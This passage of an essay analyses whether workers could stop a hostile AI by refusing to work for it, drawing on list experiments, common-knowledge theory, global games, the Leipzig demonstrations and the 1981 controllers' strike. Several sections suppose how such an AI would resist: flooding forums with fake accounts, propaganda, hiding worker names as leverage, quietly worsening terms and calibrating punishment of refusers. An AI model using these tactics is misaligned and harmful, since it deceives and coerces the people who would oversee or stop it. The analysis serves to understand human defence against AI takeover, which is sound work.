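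The gaps in China are larger. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) found that more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support at only 50 to 70 percent. It also estimated that fear of repression kept about 40 percent from joining protests against the regime. *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, 2019) found gaps of 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points on four questions about support for the regime.

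The method has several known weaknesses:

- It is imprecise. With 1,600 people split into two groups and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error is around ten percentage points either way. For a direct question to the same people it is about two.
- People tend to undercount when a list is longer, whatever the added item is, so some of the apparent concealment may come from inattention.
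- Someone who supports every name on a list, or none, reveals their opinion by giving the total.
- A frightened person may give a false number anyway, and an online sample is not a cross-section of the country.

The second weakness makes concealment look larger than it is when the sensitive item is support for a ruler, and the last can make it look smaller. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) pooled three decades of list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* and found that the results typically differed from direct answers by less than ten percentage points. The Chinese gaps are therefore unusually large, as one might expect where people have more to fear. By these estimates, at least half of the respondents still supported the ruler or the war in private. An apparently loyal workforce could likewise contain much hidden opposition and still be mostly loyal.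 Workers who knew that an AI meant them grave harm would presumably be less loyal.

People may hide their views from one another as well as from the police. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 young married men from Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, in groups drawn from the same neighborhoods. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in the room agreed.

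The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man could choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6 percent had had an interview, compared with 6 percent and 1 percent of the other men's wives. About 9 percent of the informed men's wives were employed outside the home, compared with about 7 percent of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance.

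The Saudi experiment is the best evidence here that correcting a mistaken belief about others changes behavior. Learning that others agreed with them made the Saudi men more likely to act, whereas the Hong Kong students who learned that more people would march became less likely to go. The Saudi men had no reason to rely on others to act, since a neighbor's wife finding work did nothing for their own household, and the news mainly removed a fear of disapproval. Both effects could apply to workers deciding whether to refuse to work for an AI. News that most colleagues privately want to stop would make them less afraid of seeming disloyal, but it might also suggest that the others will succeed without them.

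More recent surveys suggest that people often underestimate others' willingness to contribute. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, questioned nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. While 69 percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, respondents guessed on average that only 43 percent of people in their country would. Nobody had to pay, so some respondents may have overstated their willingness, in which case the guesses could be more accurate than they seem.

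### Condemning the AI and working for it

Kuran's theory also covers people who hide their support. In the invented workforce, the last ten people to oppose the AI openly were almost wholly on its side. They joined the opposition because supporting the AI in public had become lonely. Kuran thought that this happened in Iran, where many of the marchers who shouted "Death to the Shah" had done well under his rule and had much to lose from a government of clerics. He also thought that fear of punishment after an opposition victory helped to bring government workers out on strike. In his view, revolutionary governments persecute their own supporters because the new rulers know how many of them might change sides again.

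If everyone knows that an AI is hostile, working for it could quickly become shameful. The pressure would then come from family, neighbors and perhaps the police, and people who wanted the wage would have a reason to hide their willingness to work. Kuran's model has only one public choice, but a worker chooses both what to say about the AI and whether to work for it. Someone can therefore claim to have quit while still working.

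The moral cost of helping an enemy in the earlier threshold formula combined guilt with the contempt of neighbors. Separating them shows when secret work pays. Let *g* be the guilt, including the discomfort of lying about it, *c* the cost of other people's contempt, and *v* the chance that they find out. If the AI itself does not punish people for leaving, a person works in secret when

*w* − *o* > *g* + *v* × *c*,

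where *w* is still the AI's wage and *o* the pay available elsewhere. Suppose the AI pays $10,000 a year more than the next best job, the guilt is worth $4,000 and the contempt $20,000. If everybody would find out, working costs $24,000 and the person refuses. If the chance is one in ten, it costs $6,000 and the person works. The two are equal when the chance is 30 percent.

Apparent refusal would overstate real refusal if some workers secretly kept working. Suppose an AI has 1,000 workers and needs only 500 to carry on. After a public outcry, 700 announce that they have quit, but 250 of them keep working from home. Newspapers report that 70 percent have refused, but the AI still has 550 workers.

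There is some evidence that what people say in public is a poor guide to what they do. Kuran noted that after elections, more people claim to have voted for the winner than did. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu (2023) studied a call to boycott the food company Goya after its chief executive praised President Trump in July 2020. Calls to boycott outnumbered calls to buy on social media, but the company's sales rose by 22 percent before returning to normal within three weeks. Much of the extra buying came from people who approved of the praise, so hypocrisy was not the main explanation. But the case suggests that someone counting angry posts would have misjudged even the direction of the change in sales. An AI's opponents could likewise misjudge support for a strike if they relied on how many people condemned the AI.

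Which kind of concealment is more common would depend on who punishes whom and on what they can see.

| Condition | If the AI or its allies punish opposition | If neighbors punish working for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible workplace | Opponents turn up, and others take their presence for consent | Work is hard to hide, so those who say they refuse mostly do |
| Remote work | Opponents still hide their views, and colleagues see little of one another | Secret work is easy |
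| Anonymous pay | Makes little difference, because the AI knows whom it pays | Removes the evidence that a bank, landlord or spouse might notice |
| Close-knit town | Opponents may trust one another enough to talk | Neighbors notice who has money and no explanation for it |

The same person can hide both opposition to the AI and willingness to work for it. A power station worker might praise the AI on shift and curse it at dinner, leaving the AI unsure of his loyalty and his neighbors unsure what he does at work.

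A hostile AI would most need workers in mines, power stations and chip factories, and those jobs are mostly hard to hide. The workers arrive at known gates at known times, so people working in secret could hardly replace a whole shift. Secrecy would be easier for suppliers whose products reach the AI through several other firms, and for people doing odd jobs of the kind offered on RentAHuman, since a person taking instructions through an earpiece looks like anyone else on the phone. If people could steer factory robots from home, they might be able to hide even heavy physical work from their neighbors.

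An AI that understood this would want to keep its workers' names secret, but it would also want to publicize its best-paid recruits. It might announce how many people had signed up and what they earned without naming them, but few people would have reason to believe the figures. Secrecy would also give it power over its workers, who would fear being exposed if they tried to leave.

Hidden work may sometimes strengthen a refusal. People who might join a strike respond to the number who seem to have refused, so 250 false claims to have quit could persuade some workers to quit for real. If the secret workers were discovered, those who had quit because of them might feel cheated and go back to work.

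A union or a government could use list experiments to estimate how many people were secretly working for the AI, by adding "did paid work for the AI" to a list of ordinary things people might have done that month. A sample of 1,600 could be enough to detect a quarter of the workforce still working. It would not be enough to reliably distinguish 5 percent from zero, and 5 percent might be enough for an AI that needed few workers.

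## Knowing that others know

If a union learned from a list experiment that most workers wanted to stop working for the AI, it could mail the result to every worker and they might all still come to work the next morning. Each would know that the AI was hostile and that most colleagues opposed it, but not whether the others had read their letters.

Michael Chwe (2001) argued in *Rational Ritual* that people facing a coordination problem need a message to be common knowledge, because each person acts only if others do. Everyone must know the message, know that everyone else knows it, and so on.

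### Three workers and a letter

Anna, Ben and Carla are the only people who can run a power station that the AI depends on, and any one of them could keep it going alone. As in the earlier coordination table, the wage is worth 4 to each, stopping the AI is worth 6 to each, and anyone who refuses to work loses the wage. Anna therefore refuses only if she thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that both of the others will refuse.

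Now a friend finds proof that the AI is hostile and tells each of them separately.

1. Anna reads her letter. She doesn't know whether Ben and Carla have had one, and if they still think the AI harmless, they will go to work. So she goes to work.
2. Ben and Carla each tell her in private that they have read the letter and would gladly refuse. But she doesn't know whether they have spoken to each other. If Ben thinks Carla is still in the dark, he will go to work, and Anna will have given up her wage for nothing.
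3. Ben assures Anna that he and Carla have talked. Now she wonders whether Carla knows that Anna and Ben have talked, because otherwise Carla may go to work.

Each private conversation removes one doubt but leaves another. If the friend tells all three in one room, where they can see one another listening, all the doubts disappear at once. *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) makes the same point about groups of three, where it is not enough for one member to know that the other two are willing. Chwe's everyday example is email, where copying a message openly to a list lets each person see who else received it, but blind copying it does not.

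Even when the three workers are in the room together, all of them going to work remains a stable outcome. Chwe (1999), in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, assumes that people who can coordinate on refusing will do so, and that they tell the truth about their willingness to refuse. Workers who are used to hiding their views might not believe each other.

Chwe discusses the objection that nobody works through endless layers of "she knows that he knows". He mentions an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two people have 99 such layers and still cannot coordinate, because they lack the hundredth. That result depends on perfect reasoning, but real people can coordinate when they are only fairly sure. Suppose everyone knows that each person has a 90 percent chance of getting the friend's letter. When Anna gets hers, she thinks there is an 81 percent chance that both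 of the others have theirs, so it is reasonable for all three to refuse on reading it. If each person's chance of getting a letter is only 80 percent, the chance that both of the others have theirs is 64 percent, just under the two thirds Anna needs, so she works.

The requirement gets stricter as the group grows. If ten workers must all refuse and letters reach 90 percent of people, each worker who has read the letter can be only 39 percent sure that the other nine have too. Coordinating a refusal would be much easier if the AI needed nearly all of its workers, because it could then succeed even if a few letters went unread.

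### Who knows whom

In a larger workforce, much depends on whether a worker's friends know one another. Chwe compares two groups of four, each with four friendships. Each person will refuse if at least two others do, but knows only their own friends' views.

In the first group the friendships form a square. Anna knows Ben and Dev, and both of them know Carla, whom Anna has never met. Anna can see that she, Ben and Dev would be enough for a refusal. But Ben doesn't know Dev's view, and for all Anna knows, Carla would never refuse. If so, Ben could not count on two others and would stay at work. Anna can't rely on him, or on Dev for the same reason, so she stays too. The others reason the same way, so nobody refuses.

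In the second group, Anna, Ben and Carla are all friends with one another, and Dev knows only Carla. The first three know they can count on one another, so they refuse, while Dev stays at work.

An employer could therefore reduce refusals without changing anyone's opinion by rotating shifts so that a worker's colleagues rarely meet each other. A crew that has run the same furnace for ten years is more likely to refuse together than the same people would be if they were spread over ten sites.

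Close friendships don't always help people act together, though. In Chwe's simulations, tight circles did better when people needed few others to join them, but scattered acquaintances did better when people needed many, because news of others' willingness had to travel further. In *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* (Barbera and Jackson, 2019), conversations with those nearby can help or hinder an uprising, depending partly on what people already believe and how many contacts they have. People also tend to meet others like themselves, so a furnace crew's unanimous anger may reveal little about the office staff.

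### The Leipzig Mondays

People who will never meet can learn about one another from the size of a crowd. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, applied this idea to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. Each East German knew something from experience about how bad the regime was, but not what others knew. Marching was risky, so each marcher gave people at home some evidence of discontent. In her account, people judged turnout against what they had expected. A small protest could move opinion if people had expected none, and the protests could collapse after a huge one if people had expected more. Moderates who marched gave much stronger evidence than known radicals, who would have marched anyway.

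The usual estimates of turnout in autumn 1989 are:

| Monday | Demonstrators |
|---|---|
| September 25 | about 5,000 |
| October 2 | up to 20,000 |
| October 9 | at least 70,000 |
| October 16 | 120,000 |
| October 23 | 250,000 |
| November 6 | more than 300,000 |

The first four figures come from the Leipzig museum Runde Ecke's pages *September 25, 1989*, *October 2, 1989* and *October 9, 1989*. The fifth comes from *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* on German History in Documents and Images, and the last from Lohmann.

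October 9 was the decisive day. The authorities had openly threatened to shoot, and 8,000 security personnel were waiting. *Zur Leipziger Montagsdemonstration vom 9. Oktober 1989*, by the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle, reports that tens of thousands of people appeared within a quarter of an hour, and that their unexpected number broke the security forces' will to stop them. The police, as well as the public, therefore learned from the turnout how many people were willing to protest.

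These numbers are much less reliable than they look. Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, traced the figure of 70,000 to four members of the opposition in a church office. When journalists telephoned for a number, one of the four said 50,000, another said 90,000, and they settled on something in between. Opp measured the area the crowd had covered, 41,500 square meters, and assumed three or four people per square meter, which gives between 124,500 and 166,000. In his survey, 26 percent of Leipzig residents said they had been there, which is also far too many for a crowd of 70,000. He thought the estimates for the other Mondays were unreliable too. The next time the journalists called, one of the four said there must be more people than the week before, and the office gave a higher number.

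This makes Lohmann's theory hard to test against weekly turnout. It mattered less to people deciding whether to march, because everyone heard the same number and could assume that others had too. A wrong figure can coordinate people if they all believe it, including a false one put out by an employer.

Lohmann's account needs one change to fit the AI's workers. She thought the demonstrations revealed how malign the regime was, and that they faded once this was public. The AI's workers already know that their employer is hostile, so a walkout could only teach them about each other. A recent experiment suggests that people do learn this kind of thing from turnout. Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, told Germans how many people had joined large climate demonstrations. This raised the participants'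 belief in what the movement could achieve, but did not change their views on the environment or how they meant to vote.

In a strike, workers would judge support by how many people stayed away, as protesters judge it by the size of a crowd, provided that they could see the number. An empty parking lot, a dark factory or a power cut across a city would show it. Expectations would matter as much as the number. If 1,000 workers expect 20 people to walk out and 60 do, more will probably join the next day. If a union has promised 200 and only 60 walk out, many workers will conclude that the strike has failed. A union would do better to promise little, although a low promise would be less likely to persuade workers who will strike only if many others do. A foreman who had always defended the AI would persuade more people by leaving than someone who had denounced it for years.

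Remote work would hide all of this. If the AI's workers steered robots from home, only the AI would know how many had logged on.

### When everyone's estimate is slightly off

So far we have assumed that workers know how many refusals it would take. More realistically, each would have a slightly different rough estimate. Economists study this with global games, coordination games in which everyone has slightly different private information. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced them in 1993, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed them, and George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan used them to study the overthrow of regimes.

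Let θ be the share of the workforce that must refuse for the withdrawal to succeed. A worker who refuses loses *c*, between 0 and 1, whether or not the withdrawal succeeds, and gets a private benefit of 1 if it does. A worker who stays gets 0. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019) uses the same payoffs for an attack on a status quo.

If everyone knew θ exactly and it lay between 0 and 1, there would be two stable outcomes, as in Anna and Ben's coordination table. Either everyone refuses and gets 1 − *c* each, or no one refuses and each gets 0.

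Now let each worker see θ with a small private error. The two outcomes shrink to one:

1. Workers with low estimates of θ refuse, and those with high estimates stay. Somewhere between is a cutoff.
2. Take a worker whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff. She doesn't know whether most of the others have slightly lower estimates than hers, and so refuse, or slightly higher ones, and so stay. If she knew little about θ beforehand, any share of refusals from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely to her.
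3. The withdrawal succeeds if that share is at least θ. To her, the chance of this is 1 − θ.
4. Being at the cutoff, she must be indifferent, so 1 − θ = *c*.

As the errors shrink to nothing, the withdrawal therefore succeeds only if θ is below 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.3, it succeeds if it needs less than 70 percent of the workforce. Practically everyone refuses if it needs 65 percent, and practically no one refuses if it needs 75 percent, although all would gain if everyone refused. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025) states a similar result, with a single cutoff, for errors spread evenly over a fixed range.

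Small changes in the cost of refusing can then have large effects. If the AI raised *c* from 0.3 to 0.4, by paying more or by punishing refusal, a workforce that needed 65 percent of workers to refuse would go from almost total refusal to almost none, with no change in what anybody privately wanted. The cutoff also depends on whether workers bear the cost when refusal succeeds. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) studies coups, in which plotters bear the cost only if they fail. If workers who refused got their lost pay back after a success, the same cost of 0.3 would put the cutoff at about 77 percent.

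In this model, common knowledge can help or hinder a mass refusal. If the withdrawal needs 75 percent of workers, private estimates rule out refusal, but an exact public figure makes it possible. If it needs 65 percent, private estimates rule out everyone staying at work, and the same public figure makes that possible again.

*Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models people who can attack a regime more than once. When a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest, and another attack may then be impossible until new information arrives. A failed strike could likewise keep the AI's workers from striking again for a while, even if none of them disliked it any less.

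The result fails if success benefits refusers and non-refusers alike. A worker who stays would then also get the payoff of 1, so Olson's argument applies and nobody refuses if refusing brings any loss. Both groups would share the greatest benefit of stopping a hostile AI, which is escaping the harm.

The model therefore covers only rewards that depend both on having refused and on the AI's defeat. These include pride in having helped to win, a good job in the new order, and escape from the revenge that people take on collaborators afterwards, which could be worth a lot. If these rewards together were worth $25,000 to a worker and refusing cost $20,000, *c* would be 0.8, and a withdrawal would succeed only if it needed less than a fifth of the workforce. Guilt doesn't depend on who wins, so it counts as a reduction in *c* rather than as a reward.

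Laboratory subjects don't follow the theory closely either. Baker and colleagues cite some experiments that gave the predicted cutoff only limited support, and others that were often better explained by a simpler account in which people think just a few steps ahead about one another. The formula is better for judging the direction of the effect of costs than for predicting the percentage at which a strike would succeed.

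### Blurring the picture

An employer that can't make workers like it can still affect what they know about its strength and about one another. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) adds propaganda to the global game. The regime can pay to seem stronger than it is. Propaganda can work even though citizens know this, because they can't tell a strong regime from a middling one that paid to look strong. The regime is harder to overthrow if citizens have a few precise sources. More sources make it easier to overthrow because each one costs money to corrupt, unless corrupting many costs little more than corrupting a few. That exception would apply to an AI that could write a million messages for little more than the cost of one.

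In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's *Public Communication in Regime Change Games* (2025), an opposition leader can also shift people's impressions. A regime on the brink of collapse stays silent, but its opponents do not, and they do more to shift impressions when people's private information is precise. The citizens in this model, unlike Edmond's, take everything at face value. Workers who knew that their employer was hostile would probably be more like Edmond's citizens.

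Censors can also allow complaints while removing posts that could help people act together. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before censors could remove them, then checked which had disappeared. Posts that harshly criticized leaders were no more likely to disappear than other posts. Posts about events that might bring crowds together often disappeared, even when they supported the government. One such event was a largely nonpolitical rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

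The finding fits Chwe's claim that censors concentrate on public communication, but scholars have qualified it. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, argued that the government had asked for much of the criticism that survived. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, found millions of posts about protests on the site Sina Weibo, and suggested that officials tolerated them partly as a source of information. An AI might likewise let its workers complain online to see who was about to leave. Lists of deleted posts also don't show whether deletion prevented any protests.

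There is somewhat better evidence that surveillance reduces unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched Chinese police purchases of facial recognition systems with records of local unrest. Officials bought more after unrest, which makes a simple comparison misleading. The paper therefore looked at weather that makes protest more likely, and found that it led to less unrest where the police had bought more of the technology. It counted unrest from news reports, so some of the decline could be in reporting. In the terms of the global game, cameras raise *c* because they make it easier to find and punish individuals in a crowd.

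Faked opinion is the newest of these methods and has the least evidence behind it. Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026) that groups of AI-run accounts could join communities, adapt to them and fake a grassroots consensus. They based this forecast on existing abilities and did not measure any effect. In a disputed 2025 test, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for months without telling its members, and reported that nobody there had voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI. This gives the forecast some support, but the accounts argued with people one at a time and did not pose as a majority.

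If 1,000 workers post honestly on an online forum and 700 want to stop working, the AI could cut the apparent share from 70 to 35 percent by adding 1,000 fake accounts that seem contented. A worker who knew how many accounts were fake could correct for them, but few would know. Even workers who suspected fakery could no longer be sure that a promise to refuse came from a real colleague. The AI could therefore make the forum useless for finding out what others thought without persuading anybody. It could also flood the forum with fake strikers, to catch real ones or to convince other workers that the strike did not need them. A meeting in a union hall is much harder to fake, though someone there may be reporting to the AI. Pledges that safely reveal how many people have signed could also help.

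The quietest method is to avoid giving people anything to notice together. In 1977 the Egyptian government tried to raise the price of bread and set off major riots. Chwe reports that later governments instead gradually made the loaves smaller or replaced some of the wheat with cheaper corn flour. Customers could notice the change without knowing how many others had. An AI could similarly worsen its terms for a few workers at a time.

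### When a crackdown informs everyone

An employer that acts openly gives up this advantage. On September 11, 1989, police arrested 120 people outside St. Nicholas' Church in Leipzig. According to the Runde Ecke museum, the prison sentences that followed brought solidarity actions across East Germany. The threat to shoot on October 9 had a similar side effect. According to a Bundestag account, a local newspaper had printed a militia commander's letter promising to stop the protests, "if need be" by armed force. The letter was meant to frighten people, but it also alerted the whole city to the importance of that Monday's protest.

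When the security forces then withdrew, West German television carried the news around the country, according to *9 October in Leipzig*. By October 16, the official East German news agency and the main evening news were also reporting the march, which the Los Angeles Times (1989) called a break with tradition. People now knew that a crowd had marched without being shot at, and they knew that others had heard this too.

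An unplanned event can do the same. Chwe describes a prison in Illinois with its cells in a ring around a guard tower, so that one guard can watch every prisoner. The warden pointed out to visitors that every prisoner could also see the guard and tell when his back was turned. If the guard fell asleep, or someone overpowered him, all the prisoners would see it and know that the others had seen it too. Similarly, if a workforce took its orders from one AI through earpieces and the system failed across a plant, hundreds of people would stop at the same moment and see one another stop.

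Repression can succeed even when everyone knows about it. The Chinese army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 became known throughout the country and the world, and it ended the protests. Everyone learned that the government would shoot and that others were afraid, which gave them reason to stay at home. A crackdown shows people both how much opposition there is and how dangerous it is to join. In Leipzig the threat of shooting was public but the shooting never happened, so people learned that protesting was less dangerous than they had feared.

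A cautious AI would therefore have to choose how to deal with the first few workers who refused. Punishing them in front of everyone would frighten the others most, but it would also show them that somebody had refused and that the AI was worried. Dismissing them one at a time, with a different excuse for each, would frighten the others less, but it would leave each of them thinking they were alone.

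## How many workers would have to refuse

A walkout can spread to most of a workforce and still fail if enough people keep working to keep the AI running. Let *M* be the minimum number of workers the AI needs to run, and *L* the number of people who could do the work. The AI has to stop only if more than *L* − *M* people refuse.

Three invented cases show how much the answer can vary. The first two use a figure of 3.5 billion, roughly the number of workers in the world.

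| Kind of work | People able to do it (*L*) | Required workforce (*M*) | Refusals that stop the AI | Share of *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed, unskilled, very few people | 3.5 billion | 1,000 | more than 3,499,999,000 | 99.99997% |
| Directed, unskilled, many people | 3.5 billion | 50 million | more than 3.45 billion | 98.6% |
| A rare skill | 12,000 | 10,000 | more than 2,000 | 16.7% |

An AI that needs 1,000 unskilled workers can carry on if one person in 3.5 million is willing, and no movement in history has come close to the unanimity needed to stop it. If it needs 50 million, one willing person in 70 is enough. In the Quinnipiac poll, 15 percent of Americans said they would accept an AI as their boss. If the same share held worldwide, and nine in ten of those people changed their minds on learning that the AI was hostile, about 52 million would still be willing.

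What workers lose by refusing matters more when a larger share of them must refuse. In the global game, a withdrawal succeeded only if the share it needed was below 1 − *c*, where *c* is a worker's loss from refusing as a fraction of a refuser's gain from victory. Where 98.6 percent must refuse, *c* has to be below 1.4 percent. The 12,000 specialists could succeed even if *c* were 80 percent.

### A thousand people or tens of millions

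No one seems to have counted how many workers today's AI systems need. In their debate, Cotra and Lee agreed on a rough guess of tens of millions, and Cotra wished somebody would map the whole production chain and track how the number shrinks.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how small the human workforce could get while the AI still needed anyone. Cotra imagined millions of robots doing nearly all the physical work, with perhaps a few thousand people filling the gaps, like the worker in a highly automated factory who still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thought the gaps would be too many and too far apart for so few people. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole to replace a cable or squeeze through a crawl space to connect one, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1 percent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He was unsure whether the total would be millions,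 tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive map of the supply chain behind AI, gives some support to his point about distance, since it traces the chain through 13 countries and more than 60 companies.

Lee's other reason was know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thought it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems on this kind of knowledge, since automating chip production would be profitable. She added that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error.

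Whether the AI needs 1,000 workers or 50 million makes little difference to a worldwide refusal, because the share that must refuse only falls from practically everyone to 98.6 percent. Lee's point about distance may matter more, because it divides the 3.5 billion into small local groups. Suppose a mine needs 300 workers and 2,000 people live within reach of it. To close it, more than 1,700 of them, or 85 percent, must refuse. That is a lot, but miners in one valley know each other, and the AI might depend on many such places. If it needed all of 200 sites, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of shutting down, the chance that at least one would shut is about 98 percent. The AI could reduce this risk by stockpiling ore, buying from a second mine or flying in workers from elsewhere, so few single sites would be indispensable.

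Their forecasts of when the required workforce reaches zero also differ widely. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that it might happen within five years. She explained how in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast. She expects that in the early 2030s AI systems will probably outdo the best human experts at any job done on a computer. They could then use human labor to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two the robots could run the chip factories and gather the raw materials. *Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, estimates that AI will depend on human-run chip production for at least 10 to 20 years, citing the monopoly on advanced lithography machines and the same unwritten know-how that impressed Lee. These forecasts are all judgments, and the essay's is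 the least tested.

If Cotra is right about the last step, most of the fall in the number of workers the AI needs, from millions to none, would happen within a year or two. A union that waited until the AI needed only a few thousand people might find that this stage lasted a few months.

### Controllers who thought nobody could replace them

The 12,000 specialists have the best prospects, and many strikers have believed they were in such a position. American air traffic controllers had good reason to think so in 1981, because there were about 17,000 of them and it took four to five years to become fully qualified.

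On August 3, 1981, the Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization struck against the Federal Aviation Administration for higher pay, a 32-hour week and earlier retirement. Federal employees had no legal right to strike. President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return and fired those who did not. *More Than a Labor Dispute* (Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz) reports that nearly 13,000 walked out and only about 1,650 came back. *August 5, 1981* (ABA Journal) puts the number dismissed at 11,345. That was about two-thirds of the workforce.

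Ed Magnuson's *Turbulence in the Tower* (*Time*, 1981) reported that 65 percent of scheduled airline flights ran on the first day of the air traffic controllers' strike and 83 percent on the fourth. The National Transportation Safety Board studied the system over the next two months, and its *Air Traffic Control System* puts capacity at 75 to 83 percent of the airlines' schedule before the strike.

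The FAA managed this by finding other people and cutting the work. According to Magnuson's follow-up, *The Skies Grow Friendlier*, about 3,000 supervisors went back to the radar screens, joining some 5,000 controllers who had not struck and 900 borrowed from the armed forces. Together they equaled about half the former staff, and many of them worked 60 hours a week. Using a plan it had begun drafting more than a year earlier, when it learned that the union meant to strike, the FAA told each airline what percentage of its flights to drop at each hour of the day. The airlines dropped the least profitable ones. Private and business planes had accounted for about 44 percent of controllers' workload. Their number fell to about 35 percent of what it had been, which alone removed more than a quarter of the work.

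The strikers had therefore misjudged both numbers. *L* included supervisors and a reserve of about 10,000 military controllers as well as the union's members. *M* was lower than the existing staff, partly because the FAA had thought before the strike that it employed more controllers than it needed, and partly because the planes it could most easily turn away had been taking up much of the controllers' time. If the 5,000 who stayed had also walked out, the FAA would have had fewer than 4,000 people, and the result might have been very different.

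Rebuilding took much longer than the FAA expected. *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*, in Dollars & Sense, reported a two-year forecast. The training school received more than 45,000 applications within four weeks, but about half of those hired failed the training. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986), an audit for Congress, found that the government had let new controllers qualify in about half the usual time and still had a large shortage. The table combines this audit with GAO testimony from the same period and GAO's *Aviation Safety* reports from 1989 and 1991.

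| Date | Fully qualified controllers | Share of the number before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,200 | 100% |
| After the strike | 3,400 | 26% |
| September 1985 | 8,300 | 63% |
| 1988 | about 9,900 | 75% |
| September 1990 | 10,800 | 82% |

Nine years after the strike, the staffing gap had not closed. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* (1987) found fewer controllers handling considerably more traffic than before the strike, so the gap mattered less by then than the strikers might have hoped.

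Sources disagree about whether safety suffered. The NTSB concluded in 1981 that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure, and *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace System* found fewer recorded errors per flight after the strike than before it. But the safety experts the GAO consulted in 1986 thought the system had become less safe, and the controllers who responded to its survey felt overworked at peak times. A hostile AI might accept more accidents among its workers, which would let it run a mine or a power line with fewer people than a careful employer would use.

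The AI would also have a harder time finding people to replace strikers. The 45,000 applicants were trying to join their own country's government, in a dispute where the public mostly sided with the president. Far fewer trained people might apply to work for a known enemy, though the AI would need only a small fraction of 45,000 to fill 2,000 vacancies.

### Small groups that did stop traffic

In the same month, a smaller group had more success. Canadian controllers, acting over a dispute in another country, refused for two days to handle North Atlantic flights between the United States and Europe, which caused chaos in terminals in New York, Boston, London and Rome. Two days was presumably too short for the airlines or the Canadian government to find a way around them, whereas the FAA had been preparing for more than a year.

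Spain had a more complete stoppage on December 3, 2010, when a long dispute between the government and its air traffic controllers, who numbered only in the low thousands, led to the closure of the country's airspace. The government blamed a wildcat strike, and its critics called the closure a lockout. The government had no substitutes ready, so the next day it declared a state of alert and conscripted the controllers under military law, and flights resumed. A hostile AI with the means to do so could also try to force workers back.

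These cases suggest that rare skill is not enough by itself. The Canadian and Spanish controllers also provided a service that nobody can store, since a flight needs a controller at the moment it crosses the ocean. Chips already in data centers, by contrast, would keep running for years if every chip factory closed. An AI could probably survive longer without the world's most irreplaceable chip engineers than without the less specialized people who keep its power stations running. A strike by the engineers could still prevent it from growing, which would matter a great deal if it needed more computing power to become self-sufficient.

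### Why the required number changes

The controllers' strike also shows that *L* and *M* depend on how long a refusal lasts. On the first morning, *L* is whoever is qualified and nearby. Within months it includes people from other branches, and within years people from outside the trade.

Suppose 4,000 of the 12,000 specialists refuse. The AI then has 8,000 of the 10,000 it needs, so it has to stop. But if it can keep its equipment intact, it can start up again after two or three years by recruiting only 4,000 trainees, assuming half of them fail, as half did at the FAA. This also assumes that the remaining specialists are willing to teach. GAO found problems with the quality of on-the-job training after the strike, as one would expect when a quarter of the experienced people had to train everybody else while doing their own work.

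The AI itself might train workers fastest. If its directions raised output tenfold, as Davidson and Hadshar guess in their paper for Forethought, and cut the required workforce by the same factor, the AI would need 5 million workers instead of 50 million, and the share that had to refuse would rise from 98.6 to 99.86 percent. For specialists the change could be much worse. If an AI knew the settings of every machine in the factory and could talk an unskilled person through them, *L*, the number of people able to do the work, would jump from 12,000 to millions. Stopping the AI would then require nearly all of them to refuse, instead of 2,001. Lee's unwritten know-how prevents this for as long as the AI lacks it.

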